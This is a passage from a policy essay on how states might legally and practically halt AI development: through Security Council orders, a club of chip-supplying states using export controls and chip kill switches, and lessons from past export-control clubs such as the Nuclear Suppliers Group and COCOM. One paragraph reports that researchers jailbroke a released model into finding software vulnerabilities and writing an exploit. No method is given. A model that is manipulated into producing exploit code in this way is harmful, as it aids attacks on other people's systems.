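Happold's objection, however, may become weaker. An order that lasts 12 months and follows a particular accident looks more like a response to a crisis than like general legislation. Even if the danger comes from many companies in many countries, the Council could point to an event and set a date on which the duties end. But this defence would not cover a permanent authority that could order further halts whenever it saw a danger. By creating one, the Council would give a new body a general power over all states,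 which, on Happold's reasoning, the Council does not have and so cannot give.

Subsidiarity is also less of an obstacle than it first appears. No single country can halt AI worldwide, and a few that refuse can defeat everyone else's efforts, so the decision to stop belongs at the international level if it belongs anywhere. Governments could still decide which of their chips to switch off, as they decided how to carry out Resolution 1540. The complaint that the permanent members exempt themselves would also lose much of its force, because the same percentage cut would take far more chips from the United States and China than from anyone else. It would regain that force if the permanent members exempted their military data centres. Resolution 1422 suggests that at least one of them might demand this exemption in return for not using its veto.

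The argument from urgency depends on whether an emergency has already happened. Resolution 1540 took seven months from Bush's speech to the vote, with no recent attack of the kind it was meant to prevent. Resolution 1373 took 17 days after an attack that had killed almost 3,000 people, and its drafters could copy from a finished treaty. Supporters of a halt could also have text ready before any emergency by agreeing on definitions of industrial compute and methods of counting chips. Existing drafts such as MIRI's could supply some of it.

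A halt would also need much faster compliance. Governments had six months to submit a first report under Resolution 1540, which is half the length of the example order. At the pace they actually reported, about a third of states would still not have reported a year after the halt ended. Most of those states have few AI chips, so their delay would matter less. The countries with large data centres have the officials and engineers to act quickly, so the speed of a halt would depend mainly on whether they were willing to.

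Governments would have good reason to doubt that a halt authority founded in an emergency would be temporary. An expiry clause covering both the order and the authority would not remove that doubt, because the 1540 Committee, created in 2004, outlasted its original end date.

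## Founding by agreement among chip-producing states

The few governments that control AI chip production could form a supplier club by each changing their own export rules, without a ratified treaty or a Security Council vote. By agreeing on conditions of sale, they could gain power over data centres in countries outside the club. The United States, one of these governments, has already exercised power with global reach. In June 2026, a letter from its Commerce Department led an AI company to withdraw two models worldwide within hours.

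### The chokepoints

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that only one or a few firms can perform, and making an AI chip involves several. One company designs the chip and another prints the design onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which cost more than $150 million each. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. The shares below are rough figures for 2025.

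| Step | Leading firms | Share | If the home state withheld it, new AI chips would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States), followed by other American firms | Nvidia: 80 to 90 per cent of AI chip sales by most estimates | At once |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), followed by Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (United States) | TSMC: about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips | Almost at once |
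| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | SK Hynix: more than half | Within months, as stocks ran out |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100 per cent | After years, because installed machines keep working |

The Dutch monopoly on EUV machines is the most complete but the slowest to take effect, because it determines who can build new factories and has little influence on what existing ones produce this year. Japan belongs in the club because its firms supply most of the light-sensitive coatings that EUV machines need. The United States has the widest reach, since chip designers everywhere rely on American software and ASML's machines contain American parts.

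Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that these five suppliers are all American allies, so an agreement would need only a small group. He expects the concentration to last, because the industry took decades and trillions of dollars to build.

### From export licences to a power to halt

To found a halt authority this way, each supplier government would require a licence for every export of industrial AI chips and of the machines and memory needed to make them. The governments' rules would have to match, or a buyer refused by one country would go to another. In most of these countries, a ministry can add goods to the export control list by regulation.

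The governments would then attach conditions to the licences, as the United States already does in individual cases. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. A club could also require buyers to cut their computing whenever the halt authority orders it.

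A buyer might break that promise once it had the chips. Chips that run only with the club's periodic permission, as in Buterin's signature scheme, would make this much harder.

A supplier club would ask Nvidia to build kill switches into its chips, and such chips may be hard to sell. After an American senator proposed compulsory location checks for exported AI chips in May 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in one of its products. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them.

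### New chips and installed chips

A ban on chip sales would stop AI compute from growing, but chips already installed would keep running. If the world's AI compute would otherwise double in a year, a complete ban on new chips would leave the world at the end of that year with half the compute it would have had, but as much as it had when the ban began. If a tenth of the remaining chips wore out each year, compute would take 22 years to fall by 90 per cent.

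The club could still threaten to withhold future chips from any country that kept its existing ones running. This threat is weak during the halt, because a country that obeyed would have little use for new chips either, so it has to cover the years afterwards. If the club refused to sell more chips to a country that had run all of its own through the halt, and everyone else's compute doubled each year afterwards, that country's compute relative to theirs would fall to an eighth of its starting level within three years. The penalty is heavy but comes late, and a government might accept it if it expected a year at full power to give it a decisive lead.

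Suppliers do at least know where they sent most of the chips already installed. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and police agencies combine supply-chain records with compulsory reporting, electricity-use data, inspections and whistleblower tips. But someone with local authority would still have to turn the chips off.

Many of the AI chips already installed are in the supplier states. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in a large sample of AI clusters, and China about 15 per cent. The club's hardest decision would therefore be about data centres in its members' own territory, which export rules don't cover.

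### The Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote the fullest proposal for such a club in September 2024 and posted it online in July 2025. His Secure Chips Agreement would work alongside an International AI Agency, which would set safety standards and monitor compliance. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. A state that later met the standards could buy again. Belfield modeled the agreement on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes nuclear exports conditional on IAEA inspections.

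Belfield would build the system in four phases:

1. Every advanced AI chip gets a unique identity, and a registry tracks it from the factory to its destruction. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Each holder of a chip becomes responsible for it, and auditors check a random selection. If a chip disappears, the last recorded holder answers for it.
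3. Members require security hardware in new chips. It could verify location, limit how many chips a user can link together, or stop a chip that lacks a current certificate. It could also require several parties to approve a large training run before it starts.
4. Members withhold chips from states outside the agency.

The location check measures the time between sending a chip a coded message and receiving its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so the round trip to a chip 8,000 kilometres away takes at least 53 milliseconds, which is too long for the chip to appear to be in the next city.

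Belfield would limit the agreement to high-end chips, which he estimates are about one in 400,000 of all chips made, so phones and cars would be unaffected. He also argues that states could not easily evade it by stockpiling, because each generation of chips soon becomes obsolete. Members would have reason to uphold the agreement, since a "compute haven" with lax rules would undermine both their safety and their industries.

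He acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and rival supply chains, that it would divide states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those not, and that it could antagonise China. He replies mainly that existing export controls already do all this, and that his plan would at least give China a way to regain access. He probably underestimated smuggling, which he described as relatively small. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, later estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

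The larger gap, for a halt, is that the agreement restrains buyers while suppliers continue developing AI. Belfield's paper also proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced AI themselves in a joint project. A halt authority could make good use of his registry and certificates, but its members would have to accept the same certificates on their own chips and let someone else control those certificates.

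### How the chip-producing states coordinate now

The present system began on 7 October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Some of the rules also cover foreign goods made with American technology, which lets Washington restrict some sales by companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands. American officials tightened the rules in October 2023, after Nvidia had designed chips that fell just below the limits, and extended them to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

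Japan and the Netherlands reached an unpublished understanding with the United States in January 2023, and each then acted under its own law. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did the same in September for some of ASML's older but still capable machines. It had already kept ASML's EUV machines out of China. This founding by parallel regulation took 11 months, from the first American rule to the Dutch rule in September. The Dutch widened their controls in 2024 and again in 2025.

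American policy on chip exports has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports to most countries. It was the closest any government has come to rationing the world's AI compute. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, saying it "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, but relented in July and then arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25 per cent share. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered applications for such sales case by case, instead of presuming refusal.

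Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI and its supply chains, began in December 2025. By June 2026 it had 24 members, and 35 countries had signed its joint statement on the opportunities of AI, according to the news agency IANS' *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, called it a flexible "two-way street" in Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). Its projects include a logistics platform in Panama and a manufacturing course with Stanford University.

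Pax Silica could give a halt club a place to meet, but its purpose is nearly the opposite of a halt. Helberg told IANS that "there's no ceiling to technology", and his government treats AI as a source of growth. The group also has 24 members, many more than the number of states that control a chokepoint. Most could be useful as hosts of data centres but could not stop a shipment of chips.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

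On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

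A jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, triggered the export controls. Researchers at Amazon had induced Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, the government asked Anthropic to fix the fault or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. An official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including a Chinese one, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same code.

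Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

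The order was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence from that moment, without public notice or consultation. According to Rozenshtein, the Commerce Department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Applying one to a model was new, and the legal basis for doing so was doubtful. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence in a short list of countries but covered foreigners from every country. The essay also argues that answering a prompt may not "export" anything, since the user never receives the model and the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

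Shipping a chip abroad is plainly an export, but renting time on one over the internet may not be, and a company that cannot buy chips can often rent them. The US House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to close that gap. A supplier club would need a similar rule in every member state.

The episode also changed how other companies behaved. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary framework for showing new models to the government, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a wider launch. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. His later Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026),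 notes that the government has not published the framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Allies would want to know this before committing their own chip industries to a joint halt.

The case is a better precedent for speed than anything in the history of treaties or the Security Council, but the halt was narrow. The chips that had run Fable 5 could run other models the same evening, and every other developer continued. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the government backed down because comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. The new filter suggests that the government also got some of what it wanted. Competing models would be less of a problem for a club than for one country acting alone, but only to the extent that the club's members hosted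 their developers.

### Buyers who were never asked

A customer in Brazil lost access to Fable 5 because of a dispute between an American company and a US government department. A supplier club would make Brazil's data centres similarly dependent on foreign governments. Brazil would have signed nothing and would be legally free to ignore the halt authority, but if it needed chips and could buy them only from the club's members, it would have to do what the club required.

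Buyers would also have trouble telling a safety rule from a commercial or strategic one. When Washington barred a chip as a security risk and then allowed its sale for a share of the revenue, it gave buyers a reason to doubt its next warning. The June order invited the same suspicion because, as Rozenshtein notes, the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to treat models with similar abilities the same way. Vargas (2026), in *The Chip Enclosure*, sees Pax Silica itself as a wall around China. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* that the June order set off a push abroad for "sovereign AI" under national control. If that push succeeds, fewer countries will need what the club sells.

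The usual reply is that states may choose what they sell, and the law mostly supports this. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state need not continue trading with another for longer than it sees fit, unless it has promised to. World trade rules forbid most export bans but make an exception for essential security interests. China challenged the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States answered that matters of national security are not for the organization to review.

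This reply is strong for unsold chips but weaker for a chip that a hospital in São Paulo has already bought, because switching it off interferes with the hospital's property. The suppliers could point out that the hospital knew the terms when it bought the chip, but this kind of consent means little when no other seller offers different terms. If the chip companies agreed on such terms among themselves, competition authorities would probably call it a cartel.

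Supplier states could best answer the charge of self-interest by shutting down their own chips first. The United States would lose the most computing power, so it would be hard to accuse the club of using the halt to get ahead. Exempting members from the halt would confirm the suspicion of self-interest.

### Taiwan

The club cannot work without Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state. Recognition matters less in a club than in a treaty or at the UN, because a member only has to change its own export rules. Taiwan did so in June 2025, when it required its companies to get a licence before supplying Huawei or SMIC, China's leading chip designer and chip manufacturer.

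Checking what leaves TSMC's factories would be more delicate, because an international inspectorate would have to deal with a government that most member states do not recognise. The IAEA's nuclear inspections in Taiwan offer a model. Taiwan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, and the IAEA stopped recognising its government the following year, when Beijing took over China's seat at the UN. The agency still inspects Taiwan's reactors under an agreement that includes the United States, and describes its relations with the island as non-governmental. China has tolerated this, no doubt partly because the inspections help to keep nuclear weapons out of Taiwan. China would have less reason to tolerate inspectors working for a club that excluded it.

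Taiwan would also be taking an unusual risk. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in more than half of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and many Taiwanese believe the world's need for their chips helps protect them from invasion. Taiwan's government would probably want security guarantees before it agreed to stop the factories for a year.

### China's own chips

China is the one major AI power that could avoid the club's controls by making its own chips. Its factories cannot buy EUV machines, so they make advanced chips with older equipment, at higher cost and with more defects. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions of better ones. High-bandwidth memory was another bottleneck, but in September Huawei announced that it would use its own from 2026. Reuters reported in December 2025 that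 Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. It had not yet made working chips, and the government was aiming for it to do so in 2028.

In 2024, Belfield thought a fully Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. The prototype makes "decades" look doubtful, and China could undermine a halt without catching up. If Chinese factories supplied 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and their share doubled every year, they would supply 12 per cent after two years, more than the example order allows the whole world to keep.

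China also has a chokepoint, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that chip-making machines and many other products need. In October 2025 it announced export controls on them that covered foreign-made goods, much as the American chip rules do. Trump and Xi met three weeks later, and China then suspended the controls for a year. A club that tried to halt Chinese computing could expect China to reimpose them.

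### The example order under a supplier club

If a grave accident persuaded the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to impose the example order, they could stop exports of new chips within days, provided the rules were already drafted. If they had to write the rules first, a delay closer to the 11 months of 2022 and 2023 would be more realistic.

Control of installed chips would then depend on each country's domestic law, and American law has a gap. The letter of 12 June affected American users only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. Export law would not stop a data-centre company from turning away foreign customers and running its chips for Americans. To halt those chips, the president would need another legal power or an act of Congress.

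France and India, as non-members of the club, would face a demand backed by the threat of a chip ban. Both depend on foreign suppliers, so they would probably comply if they believed the danger was real or the ban would last. China could refuse, and if it still had the 15 per cent share estimated by Epoch AI, it could defeat the order alone.

Chips that needed the club's permission would make compliance by France and India much less uncertain once those chips had replaced older ones. The permission requirement would not affect Huawei's chips.

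No single member could block the order everywhere, but each could refuse to carry it out at home. An American refusal would leave most of the world's AI compute running. Members would also have unequal power to end the halt early. Taiwan alone could keep almost all new advanced chips off the market, because the others have no quick substitute for TSMC. Installed chips would run again as soon as the governments hosting them changed their minds. This would not require a vote, and buyers could not demand one.

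The United States would face the strongest pressure to restart. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if it paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The other members' participation would add little time if China already had the chips it needed, so the American government might have to decide halfway through the order whether to let China take the lead.

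## What the record of export-control clubs shows

Governments have coordinated export controls through supplier clubs since 1949, so there is a good deal of evidence on how a chip club might work. None of the four clubs below is based on a treaty, so each government applies the common rules under its own law.

| Club | Years | What it controls | Members | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM | 1949 to 1994 | Arms and strategic technology for communist countries | 17 by the end | Both were targets |
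| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Since 1975 | Nuclear goods | 48 | Both are members |
| Australia Group | Since 1985 | Goods for chemical and biological weapons | 42 and the EU | Neither is a member |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Since 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, including electronics | 42 | Only Russia is a member |

Dual-use goods, such as AI chips and many of the parts in a uranium plant, have both civilian and military uses.

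### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. It had made the plutonium in a reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water supplied by the United States, both for peaceful purposes. Tightening the rules under the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not have solved the problem, because neither India nor France, a major supplier, was a party.

Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, chose a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear states over a large public conference, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. Seven governments met in London in 1975: Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany. Cold War rivals could evidently work together in a club when they worried about the same buyers.

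The seven soon agreed on a "trigger list" of items, such as reactors and enrichment plants, whose sale triggers IAEA inspections in the buyer's country. The buyer's government must also promise to guard the goods, not to use them to make explosives, and not to pass on the most sensitive ones without the supplier's consent. Fifteen governments had accepted these guidelines by the time the IAEA published them in February 1978.

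Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group could not agree whether a buyer had to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors or only those that used imported goods. According to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), which draws on British government archives, France would not accept the wider condition and the Carter administration turned its attention to other forums. The group held no full meeting between September 1977 and March 1991.

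Pakistan was buying equipment for a uranium enrichment plant during those years. As early as 1976, British officials knew that it might be looking for inverters, which control the speed of electric motors, to run its centrifuges. The trigger list did not cover inverters because lifts use them too. Britain restricted its own exports, then approached other manufacturing countries one at a time. Only some tightened their rules, and Stewart describes the resulting controls as slow and patchy.

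The group revived after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found that Iraq had bought large amounts of equipment for its nuclear weapons programme from Western companies, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*. France was by then preparing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which removed the old obstacle. Between March 1991 and April 1992, the members agreed on a list of dual-use goods and required buyers that were not recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. They had failed to settle either question in the 1970s.

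According to its own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group still has no secretariat or general budget, and it makes decisions by consensus at a yearly meeting. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each government, rather than the group, decides on its own export licences. The group therefore cannot order even its own members to stop a sale. A halt authority set up the same way could only publish advice about when to switch off chips.

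### Rules for people outside the room

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the "inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", provided they respect the treaty's ban on spreading or acquiring nuclear weapons. It also commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which most parties had not joined, then placed further conditions on what they could buy.

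Many called the group a cartel, though it does not fix prices or quotas and, according to the IAEA document, has no mechanism for limiting supply. It does deliberately stop suppliers from competing on inspection requirements. Without a club, a company that demanded strict inspections would lose contracts to one that did not. Some members also have a commercial interest in these limits, because a country that cannot buy an enrichment plant must keep buying enriched fuel from someone who has one.

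The founders knew their club could look discriminatory. French diplomats warned in the 1970s that special limits on sales to unstable countries raised "political dangers", according to the National Security Archive. France later resisted further meetings, partly because developing countries would think the suppliers were ganging up on them. When Britain wanted controls on centrifuge parts in 1981, it went instead to a committee tied to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because that committee was less open to the charge of discrimination.

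The complaint still appears in the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties' *Safeguards* (2025), a paper on inspections that objects to "unilaterally imposed prescriptions" and calls for states to agree on solutions multilaterally. In their 2026 account, the suppliers acknowledge that outsiders had no part in writing the guidelines and have accused the group of trying to deprive them of nuclear technology.

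The group's members reply that the guidelines fill a gap in the treaty. Tropepi (2026), speaking for the group's chair in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, pointed out that the treaty's export rule does not cover reactor designs or dual-use equipment. The members also say that few parties to the treaty have ever been refused an export, and that almost all refusals concerned countries with nuclear programmes closed to inspectors. Most members import nuclear goods themselves and must give the same assurances as anyone else.

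These replies are partly convincing, but outsiders cannot check the claim about refusals because the members keep their discussions confidential. A buyer who expects a refusal may also never apply. The guidelines also treat some countries differently whatever their record. Suppliers should be especially cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, so a country that has kept every promise under the treaty may still find nobody willing to sell it a plant.

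The nuclear-armed members also protected their own interests. The 1970s guidelines covered only exports to states without nuclear weapons, and Stewart attributes this limit to the interests of the nuclear-armed states. One of Britain's stated aims in 1975 was to preserve its status as a nuclear power. In 1992 its defence ministry worried that the new dual-use rules might make it harder to buy parts for British warheads. This is a close precedent for Buterin's fear that governments would exempt their militaries from an AI halt.

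### An exception for India

The group's 1992 rule barred nuclear exports to India, which had nuclear weapons but had tested too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. The United States had pressed for that rule, but in July 2005 it announced that it wanted nuclear trade with India.

In September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India. India had agreed to separate its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones and to open the civilian ones to the IAEA. It also promised to keep its moratorium on nuclear tests, follow the group's guidelines and help limit the spread of enrichment technology. It kept its weapons, and its military sites stayed closed to the IAEA. Hibbs (2024) reports in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* that the United States had to pressure some members directly to get their agreement, and that Washington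 saw India as a counterweight to China.

Suppose Indonesia wanted to buy a reactor. It would have to open every nuclear site in the country to inspectors and remain without nuclear weapons. India could buy the same reactor without doing either. One can defend this because India's promises brought more of its programme under inspection than isolation had, and because India had a much better export record than Pakistan, whose chief nuclear supplier had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But the group adopted a statement about India alone, which its most powerful member wanted as a partner, instead of writing a standard that any well-behaved country could meet.

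Other members also interpreted the rules loosely. Russia supplied fuel to an Indian power station after 1992 on the grounds that stopping would be unsafe. China has kept selling reactors to Pakistan, arguing that it signed the contracts before 1992. Many members objected to both, but neither country faced penalties.

India and Pakistan applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2016. The group's 2001 criteria list membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as one factor to consider, and France helped found the group before joining the treaty. China's chief arms-control negotiator nevertheless called treaty membership "a pillar" (ARY News, *China rejects bending rule for India to join nuclear club*). Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, South Africa and Turkey also opposed admitting India (Reuters, *China leads resistance to India joining nuclear export club*). Dawn reported that most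 of the opponents wanted the same criteria for everyone instead of a "tailor-made" solution for an American ally. At its June meeting in Seoul, the group decided to keep talking (World Nuclear News, *No decision on India's NSG membership*).

It is hard to tell principle from alliance in this dispute. According to Hibbs, China had itself encouraged Pakistan to apply and insisted on criteria that would make both India and Pakistan eligible. Whichever of the two rivals joined first could veto the other. The dispute has changed little since. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, still lists the consensus rule and Chinese and European opposition among the obstacles, and India was still collecting endorsements in June 2026, when Slovakia repeated its support, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms*.

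India can wait for membership because the exception already gives it most of the benefits. Revoking the exception would require consensus, so any one member friendly to India can preserve it. Founders of a chip club should expect the same pressure to grant exceptions. If a halt began and Washington wanted to spare a strategic partner's data centres, it would have to persuade the other members only once, because under a similar consensus rule it could then block any attempt to revoke the exception.

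### COCOM and the limits of a bloc

The United States and its allies set up COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep strategic technology away from the Soviet Union and its partners, and later from China. Each member could veto another member's exports, which no later club has allowed. French officials told the British in 1975 that they did not want a nuclear version of COCOM.

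Even these members, most of whom were military allies facing a common enemy, sometimes disagreed about the controls or broke them. COCOM applied stricter rules to China than to the Soviet Union until 1957, when Britain dropped the extra restrictions and others followed. In June 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered the companies to honour their contracts, and the United States gave way in November. In the same years, a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan and a Norwegian state company broke COCOM's rules by selling the Soviet Union machine tools that could make submarine propellers quieter. Western governments did not expose the sale until 1987.

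In the 1982 pipeline dispute, allied governments decided that they had more to lose from obeying American rules than from refusing. The Dutch and Japanese governments have so far gone along with similar American rules on chips, but allied governments might decide as they did in 1982 if an order kept ASML from booking sales for a year.

COCOM's targets felt no obligation to cooperate. They smuggled what they could and built or copied the rest. This mattered little because COCOM only aimed to keep them behind, but a halt authority needs those it restrains to switch off machines they already have. China would regard a chip club of American allies as another COCOM and would have no more reason to obey it than the Soviet Union had to obey the original.

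### A rival inside the club

When the Cold War ended, COCOM's members dissolved it and invited Russia to help replace it. Its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had 33 founding states, according to *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026). Wassenaar members cannot veto one another's sales, but any member can block a change to the common control lists.

Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has vetoed several additions to the control lists, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. It has also kept out new members, including Montenegro (The Geopost, *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*, 2025). The other members cannot expel Russia, because expulsion needs Russia's own vote. WorldECR (2024) adds that Russia is unlikely to leave, since staying lets it veto anything that might harm its interests.

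The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records that members updated the control lists again that year, despite the partial deadlock. But a new technology can take up to three years to be added, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Governments that want to move faster now act outside the arrangement. France put its own controls on quantum technology in February 2024, and SIPRI finds that a growing number of states and the EU have adopted controls that members had proposed but could not pass. In practice, most members now run a second, smaller club without Russia.

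The founders of a chip club would have to choose between these two weaknesses. A club without China could act quickly but would have little control over Chinese data centres. If China joined, the club would cover nearly all the world's AI compute, but China could block every later decision. The founders could reduce that problem by setting the terms of a halt in the founding agreement, while China still wanted to join. Members would then need consensus to change the terms but not to apply them.

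### A club beside a treaty

The Australia Group began as a stopgap during talks on a chemical weapons treaty, which had been going on for years and would not produce a text until 1992. In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that chemical weapons were being used against Iran, and it emerged that Iraq had bought ingredients for them from Western companies. Australia brought 15 governments together in June 1985 to align their export rules.

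Once the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, outsiders asked why the Australia Group should continue. Article XI of the convention bars parties from keeping restrictions on peaceful chemical trade with each other that conflict with their obligations under it. Iran and others argued that countries that joined and accepted inspections should be able to buy freely. In August 1992 Australia had promised, on the group's behalf, that members would review their controls with the aim of lifting them for parties that fully complied.

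The members did review them but kept the group, and its list still includes chemicals that the convention's lists leave out. Their reason was sound, because joining the convention does not prove that a country obeys it. Syria joined in 2013, and the convention's investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. India, once among the critics, joined the group in 2018. The members last met in June 2026, when they discussed the risks of emerging technologies, according to *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

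A chip club might also begin as a stopgap until states could ratify a halt treaty. Buyers would have good reason to doubt a general promise to dissolve it later. Suppliers could make the promise more believable by writing into their export rules a date or event that ends the special conditions, so that each supplier government would have to make a new decision to keep them.

### The vote of December 2021

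China took the argument over export clubs to the UN General Assembly with the resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021). The resolution expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries and urged states to promote cooperation on peaceful uses of technology, without prejudice to their non-proliferation duties. On 24 December, 78 states voted in favour and 53 against, with 32 abstentions.

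The resolution passed with only 78 votes in favour, from 40 per cent of the UN's members, and another 30 states did not vote at all. The opponents were mainly the United States and its allies, who run most of the clubs. Many developing countries therefore did not support a resolution condemning the clubs, even though it was not binding. Some may have liked the text but objected more strongly to China's sponsorship.

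The text had supporters inside the supplier clubs as well as outside them. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 sponsors when the text passed in committee, and four of them, Belarus, China, Kazakhstan and Russia, belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The ministry's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010) had said that China attached great importance to the group's work against proliferation. China can veto that group's decisions, but it does not belong to the Australia Group or the Wassenaar Arrangement. It seems to object mainly to controls that others write without it.

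China continued to press the issue. The UN collected governments' views in a report, and the Assembly passed a second resolution of the same title on 7 December 2022, two months after the United States restricted chip sales to China. It passed a third on 2 December 2024. The 2024 *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists strengthening the UN's role as one of the resolution's aims. A club that halted AI by controlling chips would thus face opposition that already has a resolution, a sponsor and a few dozen reliable votes.

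### Whether the clubs slow anyone down

Supporters argue that clubs act faster than treaties. The nuclear suppliers completed their reforms of 1991 and 1992 in 13 months, while the chemical weapons treaty took more than four years to enter into force after negotiators had finished it. But just before those reforms, the suppliers' group had gone almost 14 years without a full meeting. Clubs act fast after a shock, when their members already agree, but without that agreement they can be as slow as any treaty conference.

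States outside the clubs also adopt their rules voluntarily. Any state can declare that it will follow the nuclear guidelines, although it gains no rights by doing so and nobody in the group checks. Tropepi says many states have aligned their controls with the guidelines, and VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, from a Vienna research centre, describes them as the recognised global standard. Resolution 1540 helped, because it obliged every state to have export controls and the guidelines offered a ready-made list. This adoption is good evidence that the lists are useful, but weaker evidence that outsiders consent to the clubs' authority, since a government may copy a list partly to reassure its suppliers.

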